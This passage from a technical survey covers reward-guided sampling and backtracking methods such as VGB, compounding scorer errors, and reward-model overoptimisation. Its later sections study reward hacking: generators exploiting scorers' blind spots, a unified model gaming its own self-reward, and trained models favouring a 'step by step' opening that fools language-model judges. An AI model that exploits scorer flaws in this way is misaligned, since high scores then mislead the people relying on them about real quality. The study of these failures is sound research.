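An intermediate scorer can avoid this waste. Let V(y) be the average of τ over the generator's completions of a prefix y, which is the exponential of β times the soft value. A sampler that knows V exactly adds token v with probability

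π(v | x, y) V(y + v) / V(y).

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels each V against the next and leaves only π(y | x) τ(x, y) / Z(x), so a single pass samples from the target.

Beam search can do worse than such a sampler even with exact values. In an example adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues to strings of 20 random bits, every string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. Of the strings that start with 0, one in 1,024 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The average reward is higher after a 1, so beam search with up to 512 beams drops every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that weights strings by their reward finds one with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

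### How small errors compound

The cancellation fails with an approximate scorer V̂ because the sampler has to divide by the sum of its weights for the possible next tokens, and this sum generally differs from V̂(y). The discrepancies multiply over the length of the text.

Suppose a generator writes *a*, *b* and *c* equally often and a rule forbids *c*. In the target distribution, *a* and *b* are equally likely at every position. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, so the sampler picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Over 50 tokens, a text of only *a*'s should be as likely as a text of only *b*'s, but it becomes 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as likely.

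That is the worst case, and the error affects typical texts less. The average number of a's rises only from 25 to 26.2. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, is about 0.13. With the same 10% error, the distance is about 0.91 for a text of 5,000 tokens, so the two distributions are almost completely different.

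A late score can be just as harmful. In a second example, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the target contains 73% ones. For each prefix, the scorer outputs the correct value of that prefix without its last token. Its scores for the two possible next tokens are therefore always equal, and a one-pass sampler writes 50% ones. The scores show whether the previous token was a good choice, but by then the sampler cannot change it.

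Errors don't compound if the scorer is consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The intermediate scores then cancel, as exact values would, and the sampler draws from the target distribution defined by a slightly different final score. Training the scorer by regression on final scores does not ensure consistency.

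### A random walk that can go back

VGB treats the partial texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and finished texts at the ends of the branches. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2, a technical device that prevents the walk from cycling. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- π(v | x, y) V̂(y + v) for adding token v;
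- V̂(y) for deleting the last token of y.

From a finished text, the only move is to delete the last token. The score of a finished text is the exact τ.

If all scores are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to V(y), the weight for deleting one, so the walk adds and deletes tokens equally often. If a prefix scores 0.8 but the average score after the next token is 0.2, the walk deletes the last token in 80% of its moves from that prefix. It therefore tends to backtrack from overrated prefixes.

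In a small example, the generator writes the two-token texts aa, ab, ba and bb equally often, and τ is 1 for aa and ab, 2 for ba and 0 for bb. The prefixes a and b both have a true value of 1, but the scorer scores a as 4 and b correctly as 1.

| Method | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| One pass without backtracking | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| VGB, stopped at the first finished text | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0% |
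| VGB, long run | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

To see why the long run is exact, we can give the link between y and y + v the weight π(y + v | x) V̂(y + v), where π(y + v | x) is the probability that the generator's text begins with y + v. Dividing the weights of all links at y by π(y | x) gives the two rules above. Each link has the same weight in both directions, so a random walk that chooses links in proportion to their weights spends time at each state in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, with weight π(y | x) τ(x, y), which is its target probability up to a constant.

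The intermediate scores affect only the time spent on unfinished texts. In the example, the walk spends a seventh of its time on finished texts, compared with a quarter if the scorer were exact.

### The assumption and the guarantee

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the final score is exact and that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For texts of H tokens, the number of steps needed is then proportional to

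H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors. If the walk is at a finished text when it stops, that text comes from a distribution within total variation distance δ of the target. The chance of being at a finished text may be as low as 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the method may need many runs. Making the walk linger at finished texts removes most of this extra cost.

The errors can be large. A 10% error raises the bound on the number of steps by 46%, and a factor-of-2 error raises it 16-fold. Feynman-Kac steering also corrects wrong intermediate scores, but only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

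Standard training does not ensure that every prefix has an accurate score. A second theorem therefore requires only that the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ be at most 1 + ε on average, and it doesn't need an exact final score, but its guarantee is much weaker. With 50 tokens and ε = 0.1, it allows VGB to undersample by a factor of up to 29,000 the outputs that make up 90% of the target distribution. This factor grows only linearly with the length of the text.

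The average in this theorem is over prefixes of target outputs, so accuracy on the generator's ordinary outputs is not enough. The target may favour prefixes that the generator rarely produces and that are therefore rare in the scorer's training data, so guidance itself can cause distribution shift.

A small absolute error isn't enough either. Suppose just one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely texts is valid. A scorer that outputs 0 for the first 25 tokens is never wrong by more than 3 × 10⁻⁸, but it gives no help until the sampler has guessed all 25 correctly.

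### Tests on text

Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the a, b, c experiment with trained scorers. VGB's outputs were closer to the known target than those of a one-pass sampler, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

They also had a small language model write test cases for a Python function. They compared 1,000 valid outputs from each method with the target, using 20 random seeds. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70 and the one-pass sampler's was 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct outputs.

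In these experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished text to save time. As the table above shows, this can leave part of the bias in place.

### Masking a token again

VGB can correct the third token of a 100-token text only by first deleting the 97 tokens after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* removes this restriction for generators that fill blanks in any order. Each move reveals one masked token or masks a revealed one, at any position.

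Let z be a state with k of its n tokens revealed. Revealing a token v leads to a state c, and masking a token leads to a state p. The weights are

- s_k π(v | z) V̂(c) V̂(z)^λ for revealing v;
- s_(k−1) V̂(z) V̂(p)^λ for masking a token.

The power λ controls how strongly the scores affect which token the walk masks. Suppose masking one token gives a state that scores 0.6 and masking another gives a state that scores 0.2. With λ = 0 the walk is equally likely to mask either token, while with λ = 1 it is three times as likely to mask the first. Moves to and from finished sequences leave out the factor with the power λ, so their weights depend only on the final score and the long-run distribution stays exact.

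The factor s_k is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. It compensates for the large number of half-masked states. Without it, if λ = 0 and the scores are exact, the walk would spend only 2⁻ⁿ of its time on finished sequences, or about a millionth for n = 20.

The bound on the number of steps again grows with n² and with the fourth power of the scorer's error factor. It also includes the factor (M/m)^(2λ), where M and m are the highest and lowest intermediate scores. For λ = 1 and scores ranging from 0.01 to 1, this worst-case factor is 10,000. A variant with momentum keeps moving in the same direction for longer, so it wastes fewer steps going back and forth.

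The scorer trains on snapshots of the generator's own runs, but the walk favours high-scoring states that those runs seldom reach.

The results below are percentages of successful outputs with a budget equivalent to 16 complete generations. A Sudoku output succeeds if the grid is solved. Molecules succeed if their drug-likeness is in the generator's usual top 5%, and DNA sequences if their predicted activity is. Proteins succeed if they reproduce a required structural motif to within 1 ångström.

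| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided output | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Guidance without backtracking | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| VGB | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| VGB with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

The Sudoku scorer checks only whether the grid has broken a rule so far, so it gives the top score to many grids that have no solution. When this scorer guided the generator without backtracking, the generator solved fewer puzzles than it did unguided. Backtracking alone failed to beat best-of-16 on three of the four tasks, but backtracking with momentum beat it on all four.

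Being able to mask any token helps most when repairing finished outputs. On invalid strings of brackets, the masked version repaired 99.4% in an average of 30 moves. The original VGB, which deletes only from the end, repaired 25.6% in an average of 128 moves. With momentum, it repaired 80.9% in an average of 76.

### Denoising and renoising

In CS-VGB, Jeon and Tao extend the idea to images and other continuous outputs. Their sampler stops at a few noise levels, called checkpoints. At each one it either denoises to the next cleaner checkpoint or adds noise to return to the previous one.

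Let p(x, y) be the probability density that the generator passes through the noisy state x and then the cleaner state y. CS-VGB gives this pair the weight

- p(x, y) √(V̂(x) V̂(y)) if y is still noisy;
- p(x, y) τ(y) if y is clean.

As before, the time the sampler spends at a state in the long run is proportional to the total weight of that state's links. For a clean image y, summing p(x, y) τ(y) over all noisy states x gives the target, p(y) τ(y), which contains no intermediate score.

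The exactness depends on several conditions:

1. The sampler evaluates the final score τ exactly.
2. Denoising and renoising match, so that both produce the same joint distribution of neighbouring states. Adding ordinary noise satisfies this if the generator exactly reverses the noising process. Otherwise the sampler must correct for the difference, and omitting the correction causes a bias that more steps cannot remove.
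3. If the sampler chooses among a few random candidates at each move, it must put the state it has just left among the candidates for the return move. Jeon and Tao call this reverse insertion.
4. The walk runs long enough. The proof of its speed also requires final weights and intermediate scores that stay above some positive minimum.

Even then, the target is a reweighting of the generator's own images. CS-VGB does not correct errors in what the generator learned.

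Jeon and Tao tested the theory on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, for which they could calculate the target and match the transitions exactly. They added increasingly large errors to the intermediate scores and measured the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the target. With the largest errors, the distance fell from 2.78 after 512 visits to the clean state to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 reached with an exact scorer. Particle sampling, gradient guidance and a rival method that also renoises all continued to sample the mixture's components in the wrong proportions.

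Reverse insertion also mattered. With four candidates in each direction and moderately wrong scores, leaving it out raised the distance from 0.88 to 2.26.

### Images and robot plans

Jeon and Tao used CS-VGB to search for high-scoring images and robot plans. Some versions share the best result among parallel runs or always take the highest-weighted candidate, so the guarantee no longer holds for them. The results therefore measure how well CS-VGB works as a search method, not whether it samples from the target.

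On ImageNet prompts, the version with gradient guidance reached an HPSv2 preference score of 45.5 with about 4,100 generator evaluations. A one-way method with gradients needed about 24,000 to reach 44.9. With about 65,000 evaluations, CS-VGB reached 52.0 and the one-way method 45.7. CS-VGB also scored higher on VQAScore, which did not guide the search (0.778 versus 0.745), so the gain was not entirely specific to HPSv2. The evaluation counts exclude the reward model's computation.

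Jeon and Tao tested the value of going back by comparing renoising the current image with restarting from fresh noise, at about 4,096 evaluations. The CelebA score measures how well a face matches ten requested attributes.

| Test | Restart | Renoise and continue |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with gradients | 39.20 | 45.57 |
| ImageNet, without gradients | 32.23 | 32.69 |
| CelebA, with gradients | 0.86 | 0.98 |
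| CelebA, without gradients | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Renoising produced a large gain only when gradients steered the search. Without them, returning to a promising image was little better than starting again.

In the planning test, the generator proposed paths for 4 or 16 robots, and a plan succeeded if no robots collided. At the largest budget, CS-VGB solved 84.8% of the problems, compared with 71.2% for the next-best method and 67.6% for best-of-N. At small budgets, it did worse than two other methods that also revisit earlier noise levels, probably because it used much of its computation on intermediate scores.

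### Computation and the final score

A one-pass sampler writes 500 tokens in 500 steps. The number of steps VGB needs grows with the square of the text's length, H², which is 250,000 for the same text, and each step also needs scores for several possible next tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that such methods cannot avoid this quadratic growth, although stopping early and using momentum reduce the computation in practice.

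A better intermediate scorer still saves time. VGB's bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 10,000 when scores are wrong by a factor of 10. In the Gaussian test, larger errors required more visits to the clean state. A larger scorer improved the DNA results in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*. Backtracking makes noise-aware training less important for accuracy, but poor scores can make the walk too slow to use.

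More sampling steps cannot correct an error in the final score. With β = 5, an output overrated by one point gets 148 times its proper weight, and a longer run brings the samples closer to that distorted distribution. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid exactly, but with a learned preference model such as HPSv2, an "exact" final score means only that the sampler uses the model's output unchanged. The target distribution therefore favours any image that the model overrates.

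## Finished outputs selected or trained for high scores

A scorer can be outside its training distribution even when it is given only finished outputs. Selecting outputs for high scores, or training a model to produce them, favours both good outputs and outputs that the scorer overrates. Stronger optimisation finds more of the overrated ones. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the outputs stop improving. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

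Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the scorer rate it above every other reply. The error would barely affect the scorer's results in a test on ordinary replies. But picking the highest-scoring of 64 replies returns a flawed one 6% of the time, and picking from 1,000 does so 63% of the time.

### How far best-of-N moves

The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each output has a log ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed its probability, and the KL divergence is the average of these log ratios over the selected outputs. For best-of-N, it has an exact formula if no two outputs tie.

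Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. For an ordinary output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of N, its density is N u^(N−1), because any of the N outputs can win and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

KL = E[ log( N u^(N−1) ) ] = log N + (N − 1) E[ log u ] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

since log u averages −1/N for the winner. For N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula does not involve the scorer's accuracy, so a useless scorer moves the outputs as far as a perfect one.

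### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with this distance. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true one. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

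The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

R is the gain over the original generator, and the coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.80 at N = 8 and 0.99 at N = 64, peaks at 1.00 near N = 147, and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

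The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the same divergence does not indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation. But proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A generator five times as large gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

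Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true score to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent normal noise, a fixed fraction of the apparent gain is real, and that fraction is half if the true score and the noise have equal variances. Best-of-64 would then raise the true score by 1.65 standard deviations, compared with 2.34 without noise, and a larger N would raise it further.

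### Biases of image scorers

Searches over a generator's starting noise show similar biases in image scorers. In one test, FLUX.1-dev generated 96 images for each of 200 prompts, and a scorer chose one per prompt. The table gives the average scores of the chosen images, along with a rating out of 100 from a multimodal language model that took no part in the selection:

| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Separate rating |
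|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one image | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank under all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing images by either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other score. The aesthetic predictor, unlike CLIP, does not receive the prompt, and it tends to score stylised pictures higher. The separate rating rose in every row, so selecting among 96 images still helped overall.

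Search can also reduce the variety of a set of images, which a scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect. On ImageNet, choosing starting noise by a classifier's confidence raised precision but lowered recall, and the FID eventually worsened. Each chosen image was a convincing member of its class, but the set covered less of the variety in real photographs.

### Generators that score their own images

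Some recent models use the same layers to generate images and to answer questions about them. Such a model can supply its own training reward without decoding the latent into an image. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) defines self-verifier capture as training that raises this reward while independent scores fall.

The model Scale-RAE was trained with two kinds of reward. The semantic reward was the model's raw output for "Yes" in response to a question about whether the latent matched the prompt. The other reward, used as a control, measured how accurately the model removed noise added to its own output. Each reward was computed with either a frozen copy of the relevant layers or the layers being trained, which gave four conditions. Three external scoring models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, were used to evaluate the images but not for this training.

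With the semantic reward from frozen layers, the model's own score rose and the panel's fell in all five runs. GenEval accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. Since the scorer was frozen, the generator must have found outputs that the scorer overrated. With shared layers the drop was larger, at 9.4 points, because training also altered the scorer. On a fixed set of good and bad latents, the shared scorer's probability of ranking a good one above a bad one fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The denoising reward changed GenEval accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but it made the images less varied.

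The overrated images were coherent pictures with the wrong content, such as a van in place of a truck. By a likelihood measure, they were still typical of the original generator, so a filter for unusual outputs would probably miss them.

The frozen scorer also became less reliable as the generator changed. Its rank correlation with the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried updating the scorer on the generator's new images, using the scorer's own labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

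Their repair uses independent labels:

1. Let the scorer change with the generator for 250 training steps, then freeze it.
2. Add noise to each finished latent at several levels and sum the frozen scorer's scores.
3. Replace that sum with the panel's score for about one output in 16, choosing mostly outputs that the still-changing layers overrate relative to the frozen ones.
4. Use the differences found on those outputs to correct the scores of the others.

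The table gives GenEval results for Scale-RAE and a stronger model, Show-o2, and the change in the panel's score for Scale-RAE:

| Training reward | Outputs scored externally | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Panel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.495 | 0.730 | 0 |
| Frozen scorer alone | none | 0.449 | 0.694 | −0.52 |
| Panel alone | all | 0.515 | 0.743 | +1.39 |
| Separate vision-language model | all | 0.560 | 0.768 | +0.20 |
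| Frozen scorer and panel, no added noise | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 0.755 | +0.12 |
| The same, with several noise levels | 1 in 16 | 0.585 | 0.780 | +0.29 |
| Full repair | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 0.792 | +0.34 |

Training on the panel alone produced by far the largest gain in the panel's score but only a 2-point gain on GenEval for Scale-RAE. The panel is not an independent measure in rows where it supplied rewards, so the GenEval columns are better evidence there. The full repair beat the separate vision-language model on both generators, and a training step took 2.9 seconds instead of 10.4.

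### Random and systematic errors

Other experiments find that training can tolerate a surprisingly unreliable scorer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests supplying the reward. The training method compares several programs for the same problem and gives each an advantage A, its reward relative to the group. For a randomly chosen fraction p of the groups, Plesner and colleagues inverted every test result. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted answers, inversion turns A into −A, so the average is

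(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A.

At p = 0.2, the average training signal is 60% as strong but still points the right way.

Without noise, the trained model averaged 0.890 on correct tests. It stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, lost about 2 points at 30%, and did much worse at 40%. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors in individual programs seemed more harmful than errors in whole groups at the same rate, but each individual-program condition had only two runs.

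Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied mathematical answers. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, whatever they contain. An answer that is right with probability q then has expected reward

a + (1 − a − b) q.

Suppose a scorer accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right answers at rate b. The average reward still rises with the chance that an answer is right, as long as a + b is less than 1. If both rates are known, replacing each reward R (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) with (R − a)/(1 − a − b) restores the correct average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0. Training with this correction, or with a related one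 that needs only b, worked nearly as well as training without noise.

Cai and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without a correction for these errors, the model's average accuracy over six benchmarks fell to 17.6%, from 20.3% before training. The two corrections they tested raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

Neither experiment tests a persistent blind spot, a recognisable kind of bad output that the scorer reliably overrates. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the generator could not learn to cause them, and they state that their controlled noise does not model blind spots. In the format test, the same answer always got the same verdict, but the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

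Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35 to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of these, but otherwise accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.1 and rejects correct ones at a rate of b = 0.2. On a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31, while a wrong answer with the opening has an expected reward of 0.60. Training would favour the opening, and more samples would only make that preference more certain.

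Training with actual language-model judges gave worse results than training with real tests or a rule-based checker. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the test results, the reward rose during training, but performance on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, performance peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the real tests were used for training. Each judge was used in one run. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B on a language-model judge's verdicts lowered its average accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%, while training with a rule-based checker raised it to 15.9%.

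### Ensembles, penalties, limits and retraining

An ensemble averages several scorers, which reduces the errors they do not share. If each of m scorers has error variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance

s² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ).

With ρ = 0.5, three scorers reduce the variance by a third, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. In the FLUX.1-dev test, selecting images by their average rank under three scorers gave the highest separate rating, and Yu and colleagues also used several preference models together to choose images. But Chen and Pan's panel was an ensemble of three, and training on that panel alone raised the panel's score far more than the GenEval score. *Helping or Herding?* similarly found that, for text, ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

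With an uncertainty penalty, the search maximises the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation across scorers. If three scorers give one output 3, 3 and 0 and another 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, the first has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.8, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.6 against 1.7, so the second ranks higher. A search could use the uncertainty of a latent scorer in a similar way. The penalty doesn't help when all the scorers make the same error, and it may reject a good output merely because it is unusual.

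A limit on N stops the search before it reaches the worst overrated outputs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how this limit should depend on the amount of preference data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies and so gives no information about the quality of any others. If reply quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

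σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence allowed. Past K ≈ log(pM), further optimisation has little left to gain. Since K is close to log N − 1 for best-of-N, the useful N grows roughly in proportion to M.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose almost linearly with √(log M). If that trend continued, raising the peak score by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. They located each peak using the gold score, whereas a developer would need fresh human judgements to find it.

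In reinforcement learning, a KL divergence penalty plays a similar role. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on training settings. Chen and Pan found that penalties weak enough to allow learning did not prevent the panel's score from falling.

Retraining on newly generated outputs addresses the shift directly, because the scorer learns from the kinds of output that optimisation has begun to favour. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

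k × (d/k) ( α − β log(d/k) ) = d ( α − β log d + β log k ),

or β d log k more than a single round. They did not test this prediction, which cannot hold for unlimited k. The labels must also be independent of the scorer. In Chen and Pan's experiments, updating it on its own labels gave shorter-lived and weaker recoveries, whereas external scores for one output in 16 prevented the decline.

### What an intermediate scorer inherits

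An intermediate scorer usually learns to predict a finished-output scorer, so it also learns to predict that scorer's mistakes. Let q be the true quality of a finished output, r the finished-output scorer's rating and f the intermediate scorer. The error of f as a forecast of quality is

f(x_t) − E[ q(x_0) | x_t ] = ( f(x_t) − E[ r(x_0) | x_t ] ) + E[ r(x_0) − q(x_0) | x_t ].

Training on more intermediate states can reduce the first term but does not change the second, which is r's average error on the outputs the state may become.

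Scoring the finished candidates with r before the final choice reduces the damage from the first term, because r can reject an output that f overrated. It does not reduce the damage from the second term, because r makes the same mistake again.

A search that uses the scoring model more often also has more chances to find its errors. Guo and colleagues' step-by-step search scored 360 intermediate images, while best-of-20 scored 20 finished ones. If one input in 1,000 gets a wildly high score by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 2% with 20 inputs and 30% with 360. The real difference would be smaller because neighbouring intermediate images get similar scores, so the mistakes are not independent.

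No experiment has isolated this effect. Li and colleagues' text results with Mistral-7B are consistent with it, because scoring after every token (ARGS) did worse on the second reward model than scoring after each segment (CARDS). But ARGS also scores text that breaks off mid-phrase, which may explain the difference.

Chen and Pan's results show that scoring an output at more noise levels can make exploitation harder. With the same share of external scores, summing the frozen scorer's output over several noise levels raised GenEval from 0.544 to 0.585 on Scale-RAE. All of the summed scores were for the same finished output, so it had to do well at every level to earn a high total. A step-by-step search instead uses each score for a separate decision, so one overrated state can displace a better one.
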